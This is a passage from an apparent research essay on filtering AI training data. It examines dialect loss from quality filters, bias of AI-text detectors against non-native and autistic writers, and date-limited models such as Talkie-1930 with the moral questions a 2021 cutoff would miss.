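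Quality classifiers are a poor way to obtain this protection. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that the Wikipedia-based classifier kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that other filters had marked as toxic. The Reddit-based classifier kept 55% and 69%, respectively. Both therefore increased the share of toxic sentences in the corpus. Longpre and colleagues found that models produced more toxic text when their training data had been filtered for quality. In their data, toxic documents tended to score higher for quality than harmless ones, and books scored high on both quality and toxicity.

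### Gentler filters

A developer who wants to keep more dialect can lower the filter's threshold. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a corpus of openly licensed text, used a quality classifier with an extremely low threshold to remove only the noisiest web pages. The corpus performed better as training data than other openly licensed corpora, but this could have many causes, and the comparison did not measure which writers the lower threshold kept.

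Mohri and colleagues took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, made five filtered versions of it, and trained models of increasing size on the unfiltered sample and each filtered version, often repeating the data many times. Small models did better with the filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters (adjustable numbers) did better with the unfiltered sample when trained for long enough, even compared with versions filtered by a single loose rule. Even documents with shuffled words eventually helped, probably because related words still appeared together.

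The researchers predict that using all the text could become the best choice for a pool of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 700 times what it would take to train a trillion-parameter model once on the whole pool. They tested how well models predicted ordinary web text, educational pages and AI-written text, but did not test dialect or values. The experiment therefore shows that including the text that filters discard need not harm a large model, but not that it would make the model represent AAL speakers more accurately.

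Toxic text can also be useful in training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing, but they also had a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which let the researchers steer them away from abuse as they generated text. Up to a point, models trained on more 4chan text were less toxic after steering than models trained on none. If this holds for larger models, developers could loosen their toxicity filters, remove less dialect text, and use steering to reduce abuse. Li and colleagues did not test the effect on dialect, and steering that suppresses abuse might suppress AAL too.

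### Repairing the losses after a cutoff

A defender of the cutoff can point out that filtering is reversible. The 240 trillion tokens in Mohri and colleagues' pool all come from before 2023, and anyone can run gentler filters on them. The cutoff also strengthens the case for gentler filtering. Because the archive never grows, developers must repeat its text more often as their computing power increases, and unfiltered text did best under those conditions.

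But loosening the filters can recover only what the crawl contains. Removing C4's blocklist raises the number of documents classified as AAL from about 281,000 to 447,000, or from 0.07% of the corpus to 0.11%. If the 42% accuracy holds for all of them, fewer than 190,000 contain any AAL. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters, because everyday AAL is mostly spoken or appears in places that crawlers do not reach. A strict cutoff would prevent a developer from adding recent writing and new transcripts to make up for what the filters removed.

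Reweighting the archive would make matters worse unless someone checked the texts first. To raise the AAL share of C4 from 0.07% to 0.7%, a developer would have to multiply the weight of every document classified as AAL by ten, and those documents include the lists of search terms and the companies' imitations of Black customers. Native speakers could pick out the genuine texts, as the three readers did for $22.50 an hour, but those texts would still come from a small and unusual group of writers.

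Newer crawls can include chatbot imitations of a dialect in any quantity, and the current dialect model would probably count them as AAL. A verified-human rule could help by checking who wrote each text, but if it relied on an AI-text detector, it would add another filter with its own errors. The dialect model makes errors on both old and new pages, so a cutoff date would not remove the need for readers who know the language.

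Outsiders often cannot tell what a model's filters removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their filtering. Google's report on Gemma, for example, discloses little more than that rules and classifiers removed harmful or low-quality content. The makers of the Dolma corpus were an exception and tested their toxicity classifier on different English dialects. If developers published removal rates for each dialect with the corpus, others could see which text to restore. Developers of a corpus with a cutoff would also need to keep the discarded pages, because a new crawl cannot collect pages that have disappeared from the web.

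## Tests of AI-text detectors on non-native and autistic writers

The cheapest way to check who wrote a text under a verified-human rule is an AI-text detector, but all detectors wrongly flag some human text. A small 2023 test suggested that these false positives fall mainly on people writing in a second language. If so, relying on detectors would change the mix of people in the collection as well as shrink it. Later studies have examined how far the finding holds for other detectors and other writers.

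### How detectors work

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, sort detectors into three families. One family, token-statistics detectors, uses a language model to measure how predictable each word in a text is, for example by its probability or its rank among the model's guesses. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity, meaning high predictability, as a sign of AI.

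People write predictable sentences too, especially if they know few other ways to put something. Smirnov (2026), in *Amplifying, Not Learning*, explains the flaw by comparing these detectors with the best possible test, which uses a ratio:

probability that AI would write the text / probability that a person would write it

Suppose a chatbot would produce each of two sentences once in a million attempts. People would write the first equally often, but the second only once in 100 million attempts. The ratio of the chatbot's rate to the human rate is 1 for the first sentence, which is no evidence of AI, and 100 for the second. A token-statistics detector estimates only the chatbot's rate, so it gives both sentences the same score.

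Zero-shot detectors also use language models' probabilities, without training on labelled examples, but many add a comparison that partly makes up for what those probabilities leave out. Binoculars compares the probabilities that two models give to the same words. Fast-DetectGPT checks whether the words are more probable than the alternatives the model would have generated in the same places. In Smirnov's tests, a detector based on word rank gave a formal human text a higher AI score than an informal one 91% of the time, compared with 45% for Binoculars and 33% for Fast-DetectGPT. A rate of 50% would mean no bias either way.

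Trained classifiers learn from texts labelled as human or AI, and they pick up whatever separates the two sets, including style. Smirnov argues that they mostly amplify a measure of predictability already present in their underlying language model. Correcting the grammar in English learners' essays without changing the content raised a classifier's estimate of the probability of AI authorship by 15 to 21 percentage points, about three times as much as for fluent native writing.

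### The 2023 test on TOEFL essays

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one.

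To test whether vocabulary was the cause, the researchers had ChatGPT make the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share that the detectors flagged fell to 11.8%. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the share flagged rose to 56.7%. Because ChatGPT had rewritten both sets, the flags on the simplified essays were not clearly mistakes. But the detectors flagged the TOEFL essays less often after AI had edited them, which means they were responding to the vocabulary and not to AI's involvement.

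The same trick can hide AI-written text. Detectors flagged up to 100% of 31 college admissions essays written by ChatGPT, but at most 13% after ChatGPT rewrote them in "literary language". A collection filtered with these detectors would have excluded honest work by learners of English and kept chatbot text produced with one extra instruction.

The two groups of writers differed in more than language. Liang and colleagues compared young teenagers' school essays with essays written for a test that people take to study abroad. They acknowledged that their samples were small and that most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI-text detection in Russian, argues that formal language and a rigid template may make anyone's writing look machine-made. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from the conditions in which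 each usually writes, with a timed language exam being an extreme case.

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a systematic review concerning medical students, gives median false-positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native writers across six experiments. These medians apply only to the detectors tested, and another detector could do much better or worse.

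### Thirteen detectors on the same manuscripts

Park and colleagues had a much larger collection of 135,389 documents by non-native English speakers, mostly academic papers and application essays. Each came in two versions, the original and one that a native speaker had edited for an editing company. Nearly all of the 104,752 pairs from 2018 to 2022 predate ChatGPT, so the researchers counted any AI label on them as a false positive. They ran 13 freely available detectors, nine of which appear here.

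| Detector | Family | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | Token statistics | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Log-likelihood | Token statistics | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, 2019) | Trained classifier | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| RADAR | Trained classifier | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | Zero-shot | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | Trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
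| DetectLLM-LRR | Zero-shot | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The paper's own tables disagree about some of these rates. Another one gives 21.9% for MAGE and 75.8% for RADAR on the original texts.

The extreme figures also depend on the researchers' threshold for calling a text AI-written. They converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used the same threshold, 0.5, for all of them. Under their conversion formula, the log-likelihood detector flagged any text with a perplexity below about 148. Judging by their average score, the manuscripts had a typical perplexity of around 20, and most fluent English prose would fall below 148 whoever wrote it. The 99.8% figure therefore shows that the threshold was unusable, but not that the detector is biased against non-native writers.

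The false-positive rates of zero are also hard to interpret, because the study included no AI-written texts for comparison. A detector that labeled every text human would get the same result. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested Binoculars on equal numbers of human and AI essays, with a threshold that balanced the two kinds of error. Binoculars caught 82.5% of the AI essays, and the paper's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the human ones.

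The comparison between original and edited versions is more reliable, because the same threshold applied to both. A native speaker's corrections lowered the scores from MAGE but raised those from Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which would not be expected if those two detectors simply penalised non-native English. Scores tended to change more in heavily edited documents, though the amount of editing explained at most 4% of the variation. A non-native writer who pays for editing therefore can't know whether it will make a false accusation more or less likely.

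One of the three authors works for Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the documents. Wordvice could gain from evidence that editing protects its customers, though the mixed results do not favor its service. It matters more for judging bias that the study had no manuscripts by native speakers for comparison and tested no commercial detectors.

### Learners and native writers compared

Stowe and colleagues compared English learners with other students by running 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, 10,664 of them by students still learning English. Most of the detectors were more likely to flag the learners' essays, after controlling for length, perplexity (how unpredictable the wording is) and the students' gender, race and economic status. The effect was both statistically significant and strong, by the researchers' measure, in only four detectors. Controlling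 for perplexity may hide part of the harm, since learners' predictable wording is one of the main reasons to expect a bias.

The four detectors with strong effects were mostly inaccurate. The researchers measured accuracy as how often a detector gave a random AI essay a higher score than a random human one, so guessing would get 50%. The four detectors' accuracies were 26%, 48%, 67% and 81%. Desklib, the most accurate of the 16, reached 99%, and its average scores for learners and other students differed by only 0.1 points out of 100. So a developer who chose a detector for its accuracy on essays like these would have avoided most of the bias against learners.

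Averages for all learners can hide differences among them. Detectors were more likely to flag essays by non-White learners than those by White learners. But most detectors were less likely to flag essays by poorer students than those by richer ones, so the errors do not always fall on the disadvantaged group. The researchers work at Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, and the company's summary of the study calls the effect on learners "usually small".

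A second company-run study, *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025), found a larger gap in the same detector, Desklib. The researchers work at Superhuman, the company behind the writing assistant Grammarly. They used essays from one of the same sources and kept Desklib's default threshold. If their "recall" is the share of human essays that a detector recognises as human, Desklib mislabelled 23% of learners' essays and 15% of other students' as AI-written. But they do not define their measures clearly enough to be certain, and the precision figures they report could not come from human essays alone.

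Smirnov even found the opposite bias. A detector he trained flagged 70% of formal essays by native-speaking students and a third of *New York Times* articles at its default threshold. With the threshold set to catch 90% of AI text of a familiar kind, it flagged almost no dialect text or essays by English learners.

These results are compatible if learners differ in how their English departs from a native speaker's. A small vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less so. A learner who uses simple words correctly may therefore look more like a chatbot than one who makes many mistakes. The grammar-correction experiment supports this explanation, but none of these studies sorted learners by the kinds of mistakes they made.

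### Commercial detectors on admissions essays

The best evidence that detectors have improved comes from *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026). The paper uses 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted between 2020 and 2025, with about five essays each. In each of the three years before applicants could use ChatGPT, the commercial detector GPTZero flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays as AI-written with high confidence. Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged 0.1% or less.

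The researchers also looked for the bias that Liang and colleagues had reported, and found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or for those who had taken an English test. GPTZero flagged at least one essay by about 0.8% of the earlier applicants, which would be roughly 30 people judging by the study's standard errors. With so few errors, the comparison could have missed a modest gap, but not one as large as Liang and colleagues reported in 2023. At a false-positive rate of 61% per essay, nearly everyone who submitted five essays would have had at least one flagged.

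Researchers, not the vendors, produced these figures, although GPTZero gave them free access. An independent 2025 audit by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas reached similar conclusions. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, they tested four detectors on 1,992 passages in six everyday genres, and open detectors mislabelled up to 78% of the human text. When they capped false positives at 0.5%, only one commercial detector could still find AI text. Turnitin, which sells a detector to schools, tested its own product and reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) cites this result.

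Applicants to a selective American master's programme probably write better English than most people who use it as a second language. The studies of commercial detectors described here also do not report error rates by first language, so they cannot show whether a Yoruba speaker runs the same risk as a Korean speaker. Research on open detectors has a similar gap. *Who Writes What* (2025), which examines how authors' characteristics affect detection, relies mainly on essays by Asian learners of English.

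The low rates also apply only to texts that the detectors label as mainly AI-written. Both detectors have a "mixed" label for texts that people and AI wrote together, and anyone enforcing a rule against all AI help would have to count it. With that label included, Pangram flagged between 1.4% and 2.8% of the essays from before ChatGPT. In the worst year, 11.9% of applicants had at least one essay flagged. If errors were independent, a rate of 2.8% would wrongly flag at least one text from about three-quarters of honest people who each contributed 50. A collector who banned contributors after one flag would lose many of its most active writers, even with a good detector.

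Smirnov doubts that any detector can be fair to formal writers and also recognise text from AI models it was not trained on. None of the 56 detectors in his comparison did both. To catch 90% of text from unfamiliar models, one detector had to flag 69% of formal human writing from a source it had not been trained on. The only solution he found was to train the detector on human writing from each population it would judge. Commercial developers may have done this for English essays, which would explain their low error rates. They are less likely to have enough examples of Nigerian English, let alone Fon.

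Researchers measure false positives on text from before ChatGPT, which a date cutoff would keep without a detector. Detectors are needed for text written since then. Many people have now read a great deal of chatbot prose and may have picked up its phrasing. Measuring how often detectors flag their writing by mistake would require supervised writing or some other proof of authorship.

Human readers with the right experience could do the checking instead. Stowe and colleagues found that expert readers were right only 45% to 53% of the time, though they showed no significant bias against any group. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* describes an experiment in which five people who used language models daily made just one error on 300 articles. Hiring such readers would be affordable for checking a few thousand statements about values, but not for checking a web crawl.

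### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported being falsely accused of using AI. Chambers and Kelley describe a professor accused of having AI write their emails, and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had caused suspicion. These cases show that such accusations happen, but not whether detectors make more mistakes with autistic writers than with others.

Chambers and Kelley collected 59,947 Reddit posts, no more than one per user, from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar personal stories. They ran the posts through OpenAI's 2019 detector for GPT-2 text, which flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Posts in the autism forums were shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts cut to exactly 300 words. The gap remained, at 1.7% against 1.2%.

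Predictable wording does not explain the gap, because perplexity and variation in sentence length were about the same in both groups, or slightly higher in the autism forums. Differences in topic might explain some of it, because the researchers did not match the posts by subject. They also inferred who was autistic from the forum, and some posts dated from as late as 2024, so a few may have been AI-written. Misclassifying people would usually make a real gap look smaller, and the researchers suspect that the true gap is larger, but they tested only one old detector, which isn't enough to settle the question.

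The type of writing may matter far more than whether the writer is autistic. Park and colleagues tested the same OpenAI detector, or a closely related one, and it flagged 93% of their manuscripts, compared with fewer than 2% of the Reddit posts. A difference that large could also mean the two teams interpreted the detector's output differently. Either way, a false-positive rate from one setting is a poor guide to the rate in another.

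Basu and colleagues compared students with and without disabilities, but did not look at autistic students in particular. If recall has the meaning suggested earlier, one detector recognised 19% of essays by students with disabilities as human and 37% of essays by other students, while another recognised 26% and 15%. Disabled writers who use AI as assistive technology face a separate risk, because a detector may correctly flag their text under a rule that forbids such help.

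### What a detector does to a collection

Suppose that non-native writers supply 10% of a collection of human texts, and that a detector wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's. If it flags a share p of the non-native writers' texts, their share of what remains is

0.1 × (1 − p) / (0.1 × (1 − p) + 0.9 × 0.99)

| False-positive rate for non-native writers | Their share after filtering |
|---|---|
| 61% | 4.2% |
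| 20% | 8.2% |
| 1% | 10.0% |

If non-native writers differ from others by 20 points on some question, cutting their share from 10% to 4.2% shifts the overall estimate by about 1.2 points. On the figures used earlier, contamination might shift it by 1.1 points, so even a detector that removed every AI text would do slightly more harm than good on that question. With a false-positive rate of 20%, the shift is less than 0.4 points, and filtering would probably be worthwhile. At a rate of 1%, filtering leaves the balance between the groups unchanged.

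Reweighting could restore the 10%, but a detector that penalises simple wording keeps the non-native writers with the richest vocabularies, who probably have more education than those it excludes.

The difference in flag rates between the Reddit forums would have almost no effect on the makeup of a collection. If autistic people wrote 3% of the texts, and the detector flagged 1.9% of theirs and 1.5% of everyone else's, removing the flagged texts would lower autistic people's share only to 2.99%. Even with a low average rate, a collector could still close someone's account over a false flag.

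The bias against non-native writers therefore depends mostly on the detector and its threshold. A bad choice can remove more than half of a group's writing, while the best commercial detectors seem to remove almost none of it, at least in English essays by fairly skilled writers. Cost makes a bad choice more likely when developers filter billions of web pages, but datasets for learning values can be much smaller. A developer collecting 50,000 short statements could afford a commercial detector and could first test it on pre-2022 writing by similar people to estimate how many of them it would wrongly exclude.

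## Models trained only on text from before a date, and moral questions that came later

A strict date cutoff avoids the errors of detectors, but it leaves out disagreements that arise later. Researchers have recently built several date-limited models, which are language models trained from scratch only on text from before a chosen date, so the effects of a cutoff can be studied without waiting decades. The models discussed here have cutoffs of 1840, 1913, 1918 and 1930. Their makers mostly wanted to study history, but the models are also the nearest thing to an experiment on a pre-AI cutoff.

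*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that an ordinary model told to answer as if it were 1930 still draws on what it learned about later years. This is why the model has to be trained from scratch.

### Building a model that stops in 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. All of this text came from paper, and the software that reads scanned pages makes many mistakes. For the same amount of computing, models learned only 30% as much from the software's raw output as from human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised that to about 70%. Modern AI systems read old pages more accurately, but they also inserted modern facts.

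Talkie's base model could only continue text, and writing from 1930 contains no sample conversations with a chatbot. Levine and colleagues therefore made questions and answers out of etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then had Claude judge Talkie's answers and trained Talkie on the judgments, which they admit gave it some modern habits. After this training, a smaller version answered in numbered lists like those in web articles. A developer who wanted a model with a 2021 cutoff and no AI influence would face the same problem.

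In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text published between 1700 and 1913. Each answer in its post-training data uses only words from a passage in an old source and from a short list of common words such as "the". Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 answers, and a version of TypewriterLM wrote them for about 288,000 more.

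### How later text gets in

Library catalogues often date a journal by its first issue, so later issues can end up in training data that was meant to stop at an earlier date. TypewriterLM could give 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and Luo and colleagues traced this to a likely source, an American series on mineral resources that began in 1882. An earlier version could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. Talkie has picked up some details about the Second World War and the United Nations, although The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that its answers also call a second world war unlikely.

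Old Chinese books are harder to date because the open collections give no publication dates. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The software mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century text but hardly anything from 1644 to 1840, the last period it was supposed to cover. Liu rebuilt the corpus, using a language model to sort most of the books by date, and then searched it for signs of later writing that the cleaning rules had not used. This search found at least four books that may be too late and one medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor.

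To measure leakage, Luo and colleagues asked models about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer only if it gave the right year and some correct further detail. The better version of TypewriterLM passed for 6.2% of the events before its cutoff and 0.1% of those after it. The 0.1% figure is weak evidence against leakage, because a model that recalls so little of its own period would also fail to recall most leaked events. If it recalls leaked events at the same 6.2% rate, between 1% and 2% of the later events are in its data. The test could also miss social values from after 1913, as Luo and colleagues note, and that leak matters most to anyone who wants a cutoff in order to protect values.

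A 2021 cutoff should leak less, because web crawls have reliable capture dates.

### How surprising later events are

A second test measures how well a model predicts descriptions of events. The usual score is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) / length of the text in bytes

An English letter takes up one byte, so if a model gives a 100-letter sentence a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the score is 120 / 100 = 1.2. A lower score means the model predicted the text better. Dividing by bytes makes scores comparable between models that split words into tokens differently.

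Luo and colleagues scored 2,344 event descriptions from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 as the modern comparison.

| Base or chat model | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 | 1.30 |
| Talkie-1930 (base) | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 | 1.42 |

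Llama's ratio is about the same as Talkie's, although its cutoff is 93 years later. But Llama's later score comes from only 38 events, and each row compares a different set of events, so the similar ratios don't show that the first two years after a cutoff are as surprising to a model as the first hundred. The scores by decade are more informative. Llama's stay flat through the twentieth century, while those of the date-limited models start to rise around their cutoffs. In a separate test on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, Levine and colleagues found that Talkie's surprise scores rose most for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off. This suggests that a cutoff five years ago is less of a handicap than one a century ago.

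In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) ruled out the possibility that later text is simply harder to predict. Kocur trained Polish models on text from 1800 to 1918, then tested them and modern Polish models on words of the period, such as the word for a horse-drawn cab, and on later words, such as "smartphone". Lower scores mean better prediction. The largest date-limited model scored 0.89 on the old words and 3.95 on the new ones, while a modern model scored 1.39 on the old words and 1.26 on the new ones.

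Liu ran the most useful comparison for judging a cutoff, because it changed little except the text. Two smaller models had the same design and the same pre-1840 corpus, but one also received court records and books from later years, which made its corpus 2.7% larger. Liu tested both on an official history compiled after 1911, using a modern model to adjust for differences in difficulty. Events after 1840 were 33% harder to predict than earlier ones for the model without the extra text, and 16% harder for the model with it. The small supplement thus removed about half of the gap, while the two models hardly differed on any decade before the 1820s. This supports adding some recent text to an old archive, though predicting a court chronicle is very different from judging right and wrong.

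The 1840 corpus's coverage actually ended nearer 1820, because officials did not compile the records of the next reign until 1856. A web archive that stops at the end of 2021 would also be thin on its last few years, because people write about events for years afterwards. It would contain plenty of anger about closing schools during the pandemic, but little writing that looks back on whether the closures were right.

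### Whose morals the old text contains

Few people could publish a century ago. Yakura and colleagues note that surviving text over-represents people who were literate and connected to institutions, and that archiving and scanning narrow the selection further. Nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library. The Chinese corpus leans towards official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scripture. Four-fifths of the Polish text comes from one library's digital collection.

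Kocur shows how such a record can affect what a model writes about people the record describes from outside. Given the opening phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a mid-sized Polish model produced an antisemitic stereotype of the period, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. A larger model imitated a population study and made up the numbers, giving the province 700,000 foreign Jews and, three lines later, 82,000 Jews in all. Most Jews in Galicia spoke Yiddish, so a corpus of Polish print probably contains much more text about them than by them.

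That prompt invited prejudice. Kocur also gave the larger model 2,577 openings that named no group, and 12.4% of its continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these 320 continuations and judged three prejudiced. At that rate, about 1% of all continuations would be prejudiced, but three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. When five modern language models judged a similar set, the highest estimate of the prejudiced share was six times the lowest, so automated screening would not have produced a reliable figure either.

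Old text also contains minority positions, and *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can answer from those positions. The benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, and many questions specify who is answering. One asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have answered in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had introduced it themselves, before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong answers, taken from a colonial commission's report, credits Macaulay.

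One scoring method checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. On questions that call for a short passage from a given position, Talkie did so 24.9% of the time, compared with 13.6% for a twin that Levine and colleagues trained on modern web text. Part of this advantage must come from style, since a model trained mostly on web text assigns a low probability to an authentic answer from 1880.

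When the models had to write the answers themselves, the order reversed. On a scale where genuine period answers average 90, Talkie's chat version scored 32.9 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. GPT-5.6 imitated the past better despite its training on later text, which counts against the idea that only a cutoff can preserve an older outlook. However, Talkie is a far smaller model, and the modern models tended towards caricature, with too many "thees" and overly pious women. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark made from published writing mostly reflects elite experience. They added books by women and a formerly enslaved man's autobiography, but they could not test the views of people who never published.

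### Three kinds of later question

Some new moral questions can be answered by applying old principles to new facts. People have long argued about whether insurers should pay for obesity treatment, and much of that argument is about willpower. In November 2023, a trial with more than 17,000 people who were overweight and had heart disease, but not diabetes, found that the drug semaglutide cut heart attacks, strokes and deaths from cardiovascular disease by 20%. American regulators had approved the drug for weight loss in June 2021, so an archive from that year contains some of the debate over paying for it, but not this result. People who think insurance should cover preventing heart attacks but not weight loss can apply the same principle once they hear of the trial, and a model trained on that archive could do so too if it were given the result.

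Other questions arise because people can do something they could not do before, or had never done. On 25 January 2024 Alabama executed Kenneth Smith with nitrogen gas, the first known execution by that method. Oklahoma had authorised the method in 2015 and Alabama in 2018, but it remained a specialist subject because no one had yet been executed that way. People who reject all executions can judge it by old principles, but people who accept only painless ones need to know what happened. Text from before the execution would mislead them, because supporters had predicted that the prisoner would quickly lose consciousness, whereas witnesses said that Smith shook and convulsed for minutes. Someone who knew this would still have to weigh nitrogen against lethal injection, which Alabama had tried and failed to carry out on Smith in November 2022.

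The hardest questions concern a new kind of being or relationship. In September 2023 researchers in Israel published work on human embryo models grown from stem cells, without egg or sperm, that resembled embryos about 14 days old. Other teams had reported structures resembling first-week embryos in 2021, and specialists were already debating them, but the subject got little public attention. Many countries forbid growing a human embryo in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and it is unclear how to count the days for a model that was never fertilised.

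The difficulty extends to the reasons behind a rule. Some people would protect an embryo because it could become a person, and others because of what it already is. For ordinary embryos, these reasons nearly always led to the same conclusion, so older text rarely shows which one a writer would keep if they conflicted. They can lead to different conclusions about an embryo model that looks like an embryo but could never become a baby. Companion chatbots raise a similar problem for old ideas about friendship and loyalty. They existed before 2022, but only a small part of the public had used one.

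A model trained only on old text may not be able to work out new moral cases from old principles as people do. In Yakura and colleagues' experiment, people who talked with Talkie often noticed that its answers supported equality in the abstract but applied other standards to particular groups. Text from before 1931 contained the principle of equality, but much of the argument about whom it covered came later.

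### Answers to questions the text never posed

The experiment excluded later moral questions by design. Yakura and colleagues took 12 items from old opinion polls, such as whether a married woman should take a job if her husband can support her, and required each to make sense before 1930. They had 240 people in the United States and Britain predict how either Talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge some of these. Talking to Talkie lowered people's ratings of how much their predecessors a century ago had valued kindness and honesty from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale, while talking to GPT-5.5 lowered them from 5.54 to 5.39. Old text can evidently show modern readers a different morality, but the experiment did not test how a model handles an issue absent from its training text.

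Kocur reports a closer test, though it used facts rather than moral questions. The largest Polish model was given eight openings whose natural endings lay after 1918, and it completed them without expressing doubt. It dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1896, describing a building collapse that killed a crown prince, and dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, describing a union of dynasties. If larger models behave similarly with moral questions, one with a 2021 cutoff might answer a question about embryo models as though it concerned ordinary embryos. A user could easily mistake its fluent answer for a considered view.

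A briefing might prevent this. A proper test would ask a model with a 2021 cutoff each of the three questions above, once without help and once with a page of facts, and compare its answers with a survey of people who had read the same page. None of the studies described here did this. I would be surprised if the briefing failed on semaglutide, but that is a guess about a question whose answer depends mostly on facts.

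Even a successful briefing would give the model knowledge of the issue, but not of what people think about it. A well-informed model could produce good arguments for and against nitrogen executions and still be unable to estimate whether 20% or 70% of people accept such executions. A developer could add poll results to the briefing, but a strict rule forbids them because they are data about people's values from after the cutoff.

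Defenders of a cutoff could reasonably compromise by letting the model read new facts but take its values from the archive. This would work well where a new fact settles the moral question. It would work less well for embryo models, where the archive does not show which principle people would keep. People also rarely report facts without conveying opinions, since a journalist describing an execution has to choose between "shook" and "writhed in agony".

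A model could also learn from how values change. *ProgressGym*, by Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, proposes training AI to imitate the mechanics of human moral progress so that it does not lock in the beliefs of one period. An archive that ends in 2021 contains centuries of such change, and those trends can suggest where opinion on an old question is heading. The archive contains no such trend for a question that first came up in 2023.

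### From a 1930 cutoff to a 2021 one

Models with century-old cutoffs make a 2021 archive seem more out of date than it is. Most of today's moral principles and disputes were already on the web by 2021, and billions of people who could never have published a book in 1930 were online. The old models are also small and were trained on badly scanned text, so some of their failures are unrelated to their cutoffs. The problems most relevant to a 2021 archive are thin coverage of the last years before the cutoff, the influence of AI in post-training, and the risk of confident answers to the wrong question. Comparing these models with modern ones can't show how much excluding AI text helps, because the models differ in many other ways.

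Existing models would allow a more direct experiment. Luo and colleagues mention families of models, built mainly for financial forecasting, with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024. The largest has 4 billion parameters. Researchers could put the same moral questions to the 2021 and 2024 versions, with and without a briefing, and compare the answers with surveys. The 2024 version's training data would include some AI-written text as well as newer human opinions, so either could explain a difference in their answers.

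*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) suggests a way to separate such influences. Researchers could fine-tune one model with a group of writers' works and another without them, then compare the results to find out how the group affected opinions about marriage. They could use the same design with a 2021 model, adding only verified human writing from one missing group. If the model's answers then moved closer to that group's survey answers, including on questions the added writing never mentioned, the cutoff had left out something the old archive could not supply.

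## Younger people whose views were written after 2022

Someone who turns 18 in December 2026 was 13 at the end of 2021, and had probably written little in public about war, marriage or work. An archive that ends in 2021 holds almost nothing by their age group. The loss grows every year as more children the archive missed become adults. How much it matters depends on whether they disagree with older people, and whether they will keep disagreeing as they age.

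### The cohort arithmetic

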